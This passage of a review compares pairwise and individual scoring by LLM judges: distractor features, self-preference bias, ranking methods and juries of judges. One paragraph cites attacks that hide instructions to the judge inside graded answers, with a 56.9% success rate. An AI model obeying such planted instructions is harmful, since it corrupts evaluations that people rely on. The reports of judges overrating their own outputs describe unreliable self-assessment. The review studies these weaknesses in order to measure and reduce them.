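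Rounding may also explain part of this gap. When a rewrite turns a narrow loss into a narrow win, the pairwise verdict flips, but the rounded individual scores may only tie. The three kinds of rewrite had almost identical effects, flipping 34.9–35.5% of pairwise verdicts on average, although flattery and wordiness change a text in very different ways. Perhaps any rewrite by a more capable model would have flipped many of the verdicts, since some of the original answers came from weak models such as LLaMA-13B. Testing a neutral paraphrase would have settled whether that was the case.

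In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues avoided the rounding problem by adding a real flaw. They compared a response that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Without a distractor feature, the two large judges mostly ranked the correct response higher in both formats, especially when the other one broke more instructions. When the flawed response had an assertive tone, the accuracy of individual scoring hardly changed, but pairwise accuracy fell sharply if the flawed response broke only one or two instructions. A tie didn't count as correct, so individual scoring couldn't have succeeded by missing differences. This is their best evidence that pairwise comparison made the judges more superficial.

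They also tested whether a developer could raise a model's leaderboard rank by changing the tone of its answers. They ranked the six MT-Bench models with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a score, and then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, those models rose considerably under pairwise comparison and less under individual scoring.

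But individual scoring's resistance to manipulation is of little value here, because its ranking was wrong to begin with. GPT-4 was among the three lowest models, so the judge must have ranked Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model, above GPT-4.

Tripathi and colleagues recommend individual scoring for tasks such as checking correctness or whether a response follows instructions. They advise against pairwise comparison when most of the documents are close in quality, because it exaggerates small differences. They tested four judges, all now old, that gave their verdicts without reasoning first. They left out GPT models because GPT models had written or edited the test responses, and because they could not correct those models' position bias in the same way.

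### Answers that look good but miss the instruction

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's models in *The Comparative Trap* and found that the better format depended on the documents. They compare pairwise judging to a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two engineers may pick the more fluent speaker, even if the other has better technical skills. But if both speak equally well, comparing them directly makes it easier to see who is the better engineer.

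The study used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial. In each LLMBar pair, one answer follows the instruction, while the other looks impressive but doesn't follow it. One instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other is longer and broader, but it lists uses of AI in medicine, finance and everyday life instead of giving the one example requested.

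| Judge | MT-Bench, individual | MT-Bench, pairwise | LLMBar, individual | LLMBar, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Pairwise comparison was more accurate than individual scoring on MT-Bench for every judge in the table, and less accurate on LLMBar. Its 17-point lead on MT-Bench with GPT-4o is probably due largely to ties, because the individual scores there were whole numbers. When Jeong and colleagues used averaged scores on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, which has no ties, pairwise comparison led by only 3.7 points with GPT-4o (93.9% to 90.2%), but it still led by 12 points with GPT-3.5.

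On LLMBar, where the individual scores were also averages, GPT-3.5 was about 16 percentage points less accurate when comparing pairs than when scoring answers individually. Its pairwise accuracy was 36.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have systematically preferred the more attractive answer. Its individual scores were only about as accurate as guessing. They may have contained the same bias with more noise, since noise moves a judge's accuracy towards 50% from either side.

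The results for GPT-4o-mini are stronger evidence of distraction. Its individual scores were right on 78.1% of pairs, and extra noise would have lowered that figure, so noise can't explain why pairwise comparison did worse. But the effect shrank as the judges improved. Pairwise comparison got 32 more pairs wrong than individual scoring with GPT-4o-mini, 16 more with GPT-4 and six more with GPT-4o, which is too few to show a real difference.

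Jeong and colleagues also asked a judge, apparently GPT-3.5, to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. They then read 100 of its explanations for wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. This is some evidence that the judge detected the flaw but gave it too little weight. However, a judge that has to list weaknesses will find some in both answers, so listing a correct one doesn't show that it recognised that weakness as decisive.

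### Analysing each answer separately first

Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PREPAIR, keeps the pairwise choice but has the judge analyse each answer in its own prompt, without seeing the other. The judge then receives both analyses in a final prompt and chooses the better answer. With the robot vacuum cleaner, GPT-3.5 chose the long list when it analysed both answers together. When it analysed the list separately, its analysis included the fact that the instruction was to give a single example, and it then chose correctly.

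To find out whether separating the answers mattered, they also had the judge write the same two analyses with both answers in view. The table shows each method's accuracy on LLMBar.

| Judge | Plain pairwise | Analyses written with both in view | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

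Writing two analyses with both answers in view hardly helped. Hiding the other answer during the analysis helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini a lot, GPT-4 a little and GPT-4o not at all, which again suggests that stronger judges are less easily distracted. The analyses and the final choice kept the same format, so this comparison isolates the effect of seeing two documents together better than comparing individual scores with pairwise verdicts does.

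On MT-Bench, PREPAIR was about three points less accurate than plain pairwise comparison when the judge was GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4, and about as accurate when it was GPT-4o. PREPAIR also needs an extra call to analyze each document, although the judge can reuse that analysis in every comparison. Ranking 20 reports by comparing every pair would take 20 analyses on top of the 190 comparisons.

For GPT-3.5, another remedy worked almost as well. When the judge first wrote its own list of criteria for the instruction, its pairwise accuracy on LLMBar rose from 36.1% to 53.9%. Combining the criteria with PREPAIR raised it to 58.3%. So part of the problem may be that a judge without clear criteria beforehand draws its criteria from the comparison itself.

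### Robust or insensitive?

If individual scores resist distractor features only because they rarely change, they should also miss real errors. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested both with much newer judges: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5. The judges evaluated answers to questions about images. Another model had edited each answer to introduce a mistake, for example by changing a dalmatian to a labrador. People then checked whether each edit made the answer worse, and found that some were harmless. The table gives the range across the four judges with a plain prompt.

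| Result | Individual scoring | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a real error | 32–44% | 13–23% |
| Harmless edit didn't affect the judgement | 43–50% | 13–18% |

Individual scoring was better at ignoring harmless edits but missed about twice as many errors. Averaged over the four judges, individual scores changed after 60% of the real errors and 54% of the harmless edits, so a changed score was almost no evidence that the edit had introduced an error. In pairwise comparison, the judges preferred the original answer about 84% of the time when the edit was a real error and 85% when it was harmless. They may sometimes have had a reason to prefer the original over a harmless edit, since these edits began as attempts to damage the answer.

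Making individual scoring more sensitive to errors also made it more sensitive to harmless edits. When the judges scored several specific qualities instead of giving one overall score, they missed only 25–33% of the errors, but the scores stayed the same after harmless edits in only 26–43% of cases. Some of this extra sensitivity is automatic, because a change in any relevant score counted. Adding a general rubric to the plain prompt didn't reduce the number of missed errors.

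Khan and colleagues also found that a judge can describe a flaw and fail to penalise it in either format, although Jeong and colleagues had blamed this on pairwise comparison. They used another model to search their Gemini judge's explanations for errors it had noted that hadn't affected its verdict. There were few such cases overall, but more in individual scoring than in pairwise comparison.

These edits tested whether judges overreact to small changes, but none was meant to make an answer more attractive. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested changes meant to make recordings of speech more attractive, using judges that included Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made a clip six decibels louder without changing anything else. All five judges that could compare clips preferred the louder one, which won 57.8% of comparisons on average, counting a tie as half a win. One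 of these judges, SQ-LLM, had given both clips identical individual scores, which looked unbiased because they didn't reflect the difference. People also preferred the louder clip, in 61.2% of comparisons, so checking the judges against human listeners would not have exposed the problem.

Huo and colleagues also compared concise sentences with richer versions that had the same meaning. In pairwise comparisons, the judges preferred the richer version 70.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for people. Individual scores showed no consistent preference. Lengthening the concise clip with silence or repetition did not make it win, so length wasn't the cause. The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the bias.

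Individual scoring isn't always more robust than pairwise comparison. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, cites a study in which pairwise comparison was better at resisting universal adversarial phrases, short strings of words that mislead a judge whatever text they appear in. The survey also cites an average success rate of 56.9% for attacks that hid instructions to the judge in an answer graded with a rubric. Deliberate attacks can therefore deceive a judge even when it sees only one document.

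### Length and tone in newer judges

The best-known distractor feature is length, but recent judges seem to reward it much less than older ones. *Reliability without Validity* measured length bias in pairwise comparisons on MT-Bench. None of the 21 judges had a bias above 0.011, which the paper describes as about a tenth of the effects reported in 2023. The paper used only one judging prompt and one way of measuring length, so the bias may be larger with other prompts or length measures.

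*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 rewarded padding but that five LLM judges from 2026 penalized it. This doesn't conflict with a bias of almost zero on MT-Bench, because a judge can penalize padding without penalizing long answers. Penalizing padding is a bias if the judge is supposed to check only the facts, but the town council might reasonably prefer a report with no filler.

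Tone has been a more persistent problem. In the same study, emotional language and appeals to authority swayed the 2026 judges as much as they had swayed older ones. Some of the emotional rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none.

The effect of length also varies by model family. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) tested five judges on answers paired with versions that contained extra filler. Three judges, including a Llama model, preferred the longer version, a Claude model preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually chose it. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge with both filler and useful detail.

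Scoring answers one at a time doesn't remove the effect of length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which are trained to score a single response, so each solution was scored without the other in the model's input. One model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, gave the correct solution to a mathematics problem the higher score 81.2% of the time when that solution was concise, but only 56.2% when it was wordy. An older model, DeBERTa, had the opposite bias, with 49.5% for concise solutions and 83.7% for wordy ones. The size of the effect may differ for judges that are prompted rather than trained to score.

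A judge's preference for length matters less when ranking systems than when choosing between two documents. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every speech judge it tested preferred the longer of two replies that people had rated equally. The judges' rankings of the systems still correlated with the human ranking at more than 0.9. People had rated only about 20% of the pairs equally, and the preference for length didn't favour any particular system.

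### Language

The language of an answer can also be a distractor feature. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. A judge favours English if it is right more often when the correct answer is in English. Most of the judges favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B tended to favour the language of the question.

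One possible reason is that judges prefer wording they find predictable, and models have seen far more English than most other languages. Zhou and colleagues found that predictability explained only part of the preference. They also cite several studies in which judges gave lower individual scores to answers in less widely used languages. The bias therefore exists in both formats, though none of the studies in this group compares its size between the two.

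### Preference for the judge's own writing

Many judges overrate their own responses. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with criteria that software can check. They counted how often a judge marked a failed criterion as passed, then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses. If a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. Using a ratio keeps a judge that is lenient with everyone from looking biased.

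Some judges favoured their own work even when the criteria were objective. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code by unrelated models. It judged 97% of the criteria correctly, so the ratio compares two small error rates. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored its own almost 11 points higher. Some judges, such as Llama 4 Maverick, didn't favour their own answers on HealthBench.

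Pombal and colleagues then compared formats, using only open-weight judges. Self-preference was clearly stronger in pairwise comparison than when the judge gave a single overall score or marked each criterion separately, and it was about the same in those two formats. They suggest that seeing another model's response makes it easier for a judge to recognise its own. In a separate test, the ratio on programming tasks was 1.88 for responses that judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't.

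Ties may account for part of the difference between formats. When judges marked each criterion separately, 88–98% of the cases in which they overrated their own response were ties that the response should have lost. Judges also give such ties to other models' responses, which pulls the ratio of the two overrating rates towards 1. For example, if a judge overrates other models' responses in 20% of cases and its own in 25%, the ratio is 1.25. If a format with fewer ties lowers these rates to 5% and 10%, the ratio rises to 2, although the judge still favours itself by five percentage points.

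Not every judge favours its own answers in pairwise comparison. *UDA* (2025) found that models ranged from underrating their own answers by 38% to overrating them by 90%, relative to other judges' ratings of the same answers. Comparing a judge with other judges can mislead, because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allowed for this by using trusted reference verdicts, and found less self-preference in larger models. But GPT-5's result on the programming tasks, where software determined the right answers, shows that a strong judge can still be severely biased.

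When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families on the programming tasks, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20 to about 4. It stayed above 1 partly because judges make some of the same mistakes.

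## How are many pairwise verdicts turned into a ranking, and are they consistent?

Suppose the town council invites 20 consultants, instead of two, to report on electric buses. If an LLM judge scores each report individually, sorting the scores ranks the reports, apart from ties. If the judge compares reports in pairs, we still have to combine its verdicts, such as "report 4 beats report 11", into a ranking. Those verdicts may also contradict each other or the scores the same judge gives when it reads each report alone.

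### From verdicts to scores

The simplest method is to compare every report with every other and calculate each report's win rate, the share of its 19 comparisons that it wins. *EvalAssist* (2025), a tool for setting up LLM judges, ranks documents this way.

To limit the number of comparisons, many chatbot benchmarks compare every system with one fixed baseline. In AlpacaEval, a system's score is its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. This works for systems because each one answers hundreds of questions. It is much less useful for 20 individual reports, because each would be compared with the baseline report only once and could only win, lose or tie.

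The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each document i a score sᵢ. It assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often the judge prefers one document to the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The formula is easier to use with odds, the number of wins for each loss:

sᵢ − sⱼ = ln(wins / losses)

If report A beats report B in three comparisons out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and A's score is ln 3 (about 1.10) higher than B's. If B also beats C three times out of four, A's score is about 2.20 higher than C's. That gap means odds of 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time, even if the judge has never compared them.

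Real verdicts rarely fit together perfectly, so software looks for the scores that make the whole set of verdicts most probable. A report that won every comparison would get an infinite score, so software usually adds a fraction of a win to each side to prevent this.

Elo ratings use the same curve on a scale where 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so A's lead of 1.10 over B would be about 191 points. The classic method updates the ratings after every comparison, so the result depends on the order of the comparisons. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, address this by calculating the ratings for many different orders. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts at once is simpler, and it suits finished reports because their quality doesn't change between comparisons, unlike the skill of chess players, for whom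 sequential updates make sense.

If the judge compares every pair equally often, win rates and the Bradley–Terry model put the documents in the same order. The two rankings can differ when documents face different opponents. Suppose one report wins three of four comparisons against the weakest reports, and another wins two of four against the strongest. The first has the higher win rate, but the Bradley–Terry model accounts for the strength of the opponents and may rank the second higher.

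### The number of comparisons

Among N documents there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The table shows how many calls to the judge each method needs.

| Method | 20 documents | 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scoring | 20 | 1,000 |
| Every pair, one order | 190 | 499,500 |
| Every pair, with an order swap | 380 | 999,000 |
| Merge sort, one order | at most 69 | at most 8,977 |
| Knockout to find the best, one order | 19 | 999 |

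Each pairwise call contains two documents, so if the judge compares every pair of 20 reports in both orders, it reads each report 38 times. This takes a lot of compute if the reports are long.

### Using only some of the pairs

Comparing A with B and B with C also gives some information about how A compares with C. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, use the judge's token probabilities to get more from this indirect evidence. A probability of 0.95 that A is better than B suggests a larger gap than a probability of 0.55, but a simple count of wins treats the two alike.

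Their method, a product of experts, treats each comparison as one expert's estimate of the gap between two documents and finds the scores that best fit all the estimates. In the simplest version, the estimated gap is the probability minus 0.5. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with a probability of 0.9, B to C with 0.7 and A to C with 0.8. The estimated gaps are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. These conflict because the first two add up to 0.6, not 0.3. The method spreads the discrepancy evenly across the three gaps, changing them to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so that the first two add up to the third.

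Liusie and colleagues tested this on SummEval, which has 16 summaries of each news article. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 calls per article. The table shows Spearman's rho between the judges' rankings and human scores with 48 randomly chosen calls and with all 240.

| Judge | Win rate, 48 calls | Bradley–Terry, 48 calls | Product of experts, 48 calls | Product of experts, 240 calls |
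|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 0.308 | 0.331 | 0.373 | 0.393 |
| FlanT5-3B | 0.341 | 0.366 | 0.424 | 0.443 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.297 | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.377 |

With all 240 calls, win rates and the Bradley–Terry model agreed with human scores almost equally well, but with 48 calls the Bradley–Terry model did slightly better. For the product of experts, using a fifth of the calls lowered agreement by only about 0.02 for four of the five judges, and by more for Mistral-7B. Planning the calls in advance, by always picking the pair whose gap was most uncertain, raised agreement by only about 0.005.

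The savings grow with the number of documents. On two sets of more than 500 texts each, a Bradley–Terry version of the method lost an average of only 0.008 when it used about 5 comparisons per text instead of 50. But the method needs token probabilities, and all the judges tested were small, old models.

### Sorting and shortlisting

*Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses merge sort to reduce the number of comparisons. Merge sort builds short ranked lists and merges them two at a time by comparing the documents at the top of each. If A beats B, and B already ranks above C in its list, the judge doesn't need to compare A with C. This assumes that A would also beat C, so one wrong verdict can put a document above several better ones.

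Their method, PairS, reduces this risk by keeping several possible rankings whenever the judge is almost undecided, then dropping the least probable ones as the sort continues. On SummEval, this raised the correlation between GPT-3.5 Turbo's ranking and human ratings of coherence from 0.35 to 0.42. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation stayed at 0.53, probably because its verdicts contradicted each other less.

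Plain sorting reached about the same accuracy as Elo ratings with roughly 30% of the comparisons. But PairS needs more comparisons when it keeps more rankings, and in the worst case it needs as many as the full set. The correlations above come from runs that could keep up to 1,000 rankings, so they don't measure how well PairS performs with the fewest comparisons.

To rank 1,056 stories, Liu, Zhou and colleagues first ranked a sample of 100 and then placed each remaining story by binary search. The judge compares a story with the middle story in the ranked sample, then with the middle of the better or worse half, and so on. This takes about seven comparisons per story, or roughly 6,700 on top of sorting the sample, whereas comparing every pair would take 557,040.

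The council often needs only the best report or a shortlist. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) organizes the comparisons as a knockout tournament. A knockout finds a winner among 20 reports in 19 comparisons, but the best report may have to win five rounds. If it has a 90% chance of winning each round, it wins all five only 59% of the time.

Adaptive methods choose each comparison based on earlier verdicts. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (2026), which ranks search results, argues that sorting wastes calls by treating every comparison as equally informative. A council that wants a shortlist of five doesn't need to know which report is 17th and which 18th. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that concentrates comparisons on reports near the shortlist's cutoff, and it did better than rules that ignored the shortlist. But its lead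 over standard adaptive methods depended on the judge giving the same verdict every time it saw a pair, which real judges don't always do.

### Cycles

Intransitivity is a cycle of verdicts in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking can agree with all three verdicts. A cycle can come from random error or position bias, but it can also come from a judge that applies its criteria carefully. Suppose that a judge prefers whichever report is better on at least two of three criteria:

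| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Evidence | C | A | B |

Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, as when document A beats B on costs and evidence, B beats C on costs and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and evidence. Individual scores can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often judges' preferences were intransitive on AlpacaEval, using groups of three systems that answered the same questions. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 4.0% of questions when the three systems differed widely in quality and 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21–23% in every group. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would be intransitive 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was not much better than random.

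Position bias explains part of the intransitivity. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of questions. GPT-4 Turbo produced more cycles on questions where presentation order changed its verdicts, but it also produced some where order had no effect. Averaging the verdicts from both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's intransitivity by 17–44% compared with using a random order.

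Changing the prompt helped little. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and allowing ties increased both. *ELSPR* (2025) instead filters intransitive preferences out of the data used to train a judge model.

Cycles matter less when the goal is to rank systems. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over all questions and both answer orders, they found no cycles among 20 systems. But the win rates did not exactly fit the Bradley–Terry model. As judge, GPT-4 Turbo gave itself a 50% win rate against GPT-4o, and gave GPT-4o a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus. The model therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the actual figure was 72%.

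### Why the baseline matters

Mismatches like this make a ranking depend on the choice of baseline. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked their 20 systems 20 times, using each system once as the baseline. Only 20% of the systems had the same rank in every list. On average, 61% had the same rank in any two lists. These measures are harsh because they count a move of one place as much as a move of ten, and random variation alone would make closely matched systems swap ranks.

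They then compared every system with every other and fitted the Bradley–Terry model. Kendall's tau with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena rose from 0.821 to 0.863. With 20 systems, that means four more of the 190 pairs matched the human order. Both figures include a correction for answer length, which had a much larger effect, raising the tau of the fixed-baseline ranking from 0.632 to 0.821.

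Comparing every pair of systems takes many verdicts, so the same paper proposes a smaller tournament that matches each new system with opponents close to its current score. Adding a system to a leaderboard of 20 then takes about 5 opponents instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with the human ranking almost as well as those from the full tournament.

A badly chosen baseline also wastes comparisons, even if the judge is perfectly transitive. If the council compares two consultants' reports with a masterpiece, both lose, and it learns nothing about which consultant is better. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested this with 22 systems, five judges and the 750 questions of Arena-Hard v2.0. They ranked the systems by comparing every pair, then checked how well comparisons with a single baseline reproduced that ranking.

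The strongest and weakest systems made the worst baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau with the full ranking was 0.957 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling system, and 0.818 when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest. Because o3 beat every other system on about 500 of the 750 questions, those questions did little to separate its opponents. It was also the worst baseline for matching the human ranking, with a tau of 0.324, compared with 0.581 for the best, Qwen3 32B.

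Even a good baseline leaves many questions uninformative. If one system does better than another on 55% of the questions that separate them, a developer needs 617 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With o3 as the baseline, only 45% of questions separated an average pair of systems, so the developer would need about 1,372 questions in total. With o3-mini, the most informative baseline, 61% did, so the developer would need about 1,012, which is still more than the benchmark contains. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems directly when there are only two or three.

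### When the higher score loses

A judge may give report A an 8 and report B a 7, then choose B when it compares them. This conflict is more direct than the one in Yagubyan's experiment, where judges chose clear winners between answers with almost equal scores. *TrustJudge*, by Wang, Song and colleagues, measures such conflicts and tries to reduce them.

They count a conflict whenever the document with the higher score fails to win the comparison, or whenever two documents with equal scores don't tie. This definition is broad, because only a loss by the higher-scoring document is a true contradiction. The other cases may mean that one format detects smaller differences than the other.

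They also check whether pairwise verdicts are transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. If A ties with B and B ties with C, A must tie with C. A set of four or five responses counts as intransitive if any three of them break either rule.

The rule about ties is too strict for some sensible judges. Suppose a judge can't detect a difference of less than one point, and three reports are worth 7.0, 7.6 and 8.2. It will call a tie between the first and second and between the second and third, but it will prefer the third to the first. Wang, Song and colleagues found that most of the intransitivity came from ties, so their rates overstate how often judges prefer one report to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

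The table shows the rates for 580 questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Before the change, judges gave printed scores from 1 to 5, and a pairwise verdict that changed after an order swap was counted as a tie.

| Judge | Score–comparison conflicts, before / after | Intransitive sets of four, before / after | Intransitive sets of five, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% / 29.2% | 32.4% / 8.1% | 54.7% / 17.8% |
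| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% / 23.8% | 20.3% / 3.8% | 37.0% / 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% / 14.9% | 7.2% / 1.9% | 15.2% / 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% / 22.6% | 11.7% / 2.8% | 24.3% / 6.0% |

These rates look higher than those of Xu, Ruis and colleagues partly because they are measured over sets of five responses rather than groups of three. Each set contains ten groups of three, and the whole set counts as intransitive if even one group breaks a rule. GPT-4o's 24.3% could therefore mean that as few as 2.4% of the groups broke a rule.

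For individual scores, the method averages over token probabilities and uses a 100-point scale. With Llama-3.1-70B, either change alone produced most of the drop in conflicts. Averaging alone reduced them to 17.1%, and the 100-point scale alone reduced them to 17.9%.

For pairwise comparison, the method adds up the judge's probabilities from both orders and picks the most probable outcome. Suppose the judge's probabilities for the first bus report are as follows:

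| Order | Wins | Ties | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report shown first | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First report shown second | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 1.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The usual rule would record a tie, but *TrustJudge* picks the first report. An alternative version uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, and takes the verdict from the order with lower perplexity. Adding the probabilities worked better than using perplexity for three of the four judges in that test.

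Breaking ties this way automatically removes many violations of the rule about ties, so the large drop in intransitivity doesn't prove that the verdicts improved. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o, but by only 1.2 points for Llama-3.1-70B. However, a tie counted as an error whenever one response was better, so even breaking ties at random would have corrected some of these errors.

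Coarse scores also can't explain all the conflicts between formats, since 15–29% of pairs still conflicted after the change. A conflict doesn't show which format is right. Comparing the documents may have revealed a real flaw that individual scoring missed, or a confident tone may have biased the comparison, as in the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues.

### Juries of several judges

Braun and Forell describe two ways to combine several judges' verdicts into one ranking. The first is to record a win only if enough judges agree, for example 75%, and otherwise a draw. A high threshold avoids doubtful wins but loses information when most pairs end in draws. The second is to enter every judge's verdict separately, so that a 4–1 vote counts for more than a 3–2 vote.

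Both options give a careless judge as much influence as a careful one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend the Bradley–Terry model so that it estimates each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone. Their model, BT-σ, divides the gap between two documents by a number σₖ for each judge k:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−((sᵢ − sⱼ) / σₖ))

Suppose report A's score is 1.10 higher than report B's. A judge with a σ of 1 should prefer A with a probability of 75%, and a judge with a σ of 2 with a probability of 63%. The software estimates the documents' scores and the judges' σ values together, without any human labels. Judges whose probabilities are close to 50% or contradict each other get a larger σ, and therefore less influence, than judges whose probabilities fit the common ranking closely.

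Qian and colleagues tested eight small open-weight judges. Spearman's rho with human scores rose from 0.494 with the equal-weight Bradley–Terry model to 0.505 with BT-σ on SummEval, and from 0.585 to 0.599 on Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies. BT-σ showed larger gains over averaging each document's win probabilities, which reached 0.452 on SummEval. But when judges compare every pair, averaging and the equal-weight model should produce the same order. The gap between 0.452 and 0.494 probably comes from the correction for position bias, which the paper describes only for the Bradley–Terry methods.

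The jury was no better than its best member. Gemma-2-9B alone reached 0.504 on SummEval. On Topical-Chat it reached 0.637 using only its choices, not the probabilities, while the best weighted jury of all eight judges reached 0.602. A weighted jury of three reached 0.635, so adding weak judges can make a jury worse even when they get less weight.

The weights are still useful when nobody knows which judge is best. On SummEval, the correlation between a judge's estimated reliability and its accuracy was 0.72. The estimates tracked the rate of cycles more closely, at 0.90, but that rate seems to include position bias. For one criterion on Topical-Chat, the average rate was 44%, but with six replies and a single winner for each pair, at most 8 of the 20 groups of three (40%) can form a cycle. The calculation therefore probably used probabilities from before the correction for order.

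### What comparisons alone can't reveal

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of a jury consistently prefers longer responses, BT-σ will treat this preference as quality. A natural remedy is to add a term for length or elaborate wording to the Bradley–Terry model and then subtract its effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues show why this can't work from comparisons alone. With such a term, the model becomes:

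P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b)))

Here θ is a document's true quality, x is 1 if its wording is elaborate and 0 if it is plain, and c is the judge's bias towards elaborate wording. Suppose the elaborate bus reports come out one point ahead of the plain ones. They may be one point better, with c equal to 0, or equally good, with c equal to 1. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, and in the reported tests, collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help to separate them. Position bias can be separated from quality because the judge can see the same pair in both orders.

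Software that fits this model still produces an estimate of the bias, but only because it assumes that quality and elaborate wording are unrelated. Xu, Zeng and colleagues designed their main test, in which the judge had to find the five best of 30 answers, so that this assumption held. Correcting for the bias raised the share of the top five that Llama-3.1-8B found from 50% to 82%. It made no difference for the strongest judges, which had little bias to correct. On SummEval, where the assumption fails, the correction made the results worse.

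A better test is to write the same content in a plain and an elaborate version and include both in the comparisons. The two versions are equally good, so any consistent preference between them measures the bias. When rewriting isn't possible, Xu, Zeng and colleagues recommend checking the correction against at least ten items with trusted labels before using it.

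## Which format matches expert judgement of long documents?

Suppose the town council wants to know how well its LLM judge ranks bus reports. It could ask a transport engineer to score each report, or to choose the better report in each pair. It could instead have someone write a good report and a deliberately weaker version of it. These approaches define quality differently, so the same judging format can look accurate under one definition and poor under another.

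### Choosing a yardstick

Experts often give the same document very different marks. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) cites a 1968 study in which 17 law professors in the United States all marked one set of essays, with no marking scheme to follow. Reliability was 0.58 for one professor's marks alone and 0.96 for the average of all 17. In a German study, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 practice exams on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average. An LLM judge that agrees only moderately with one expert may therefore agree with that expert as well as a second expert would.

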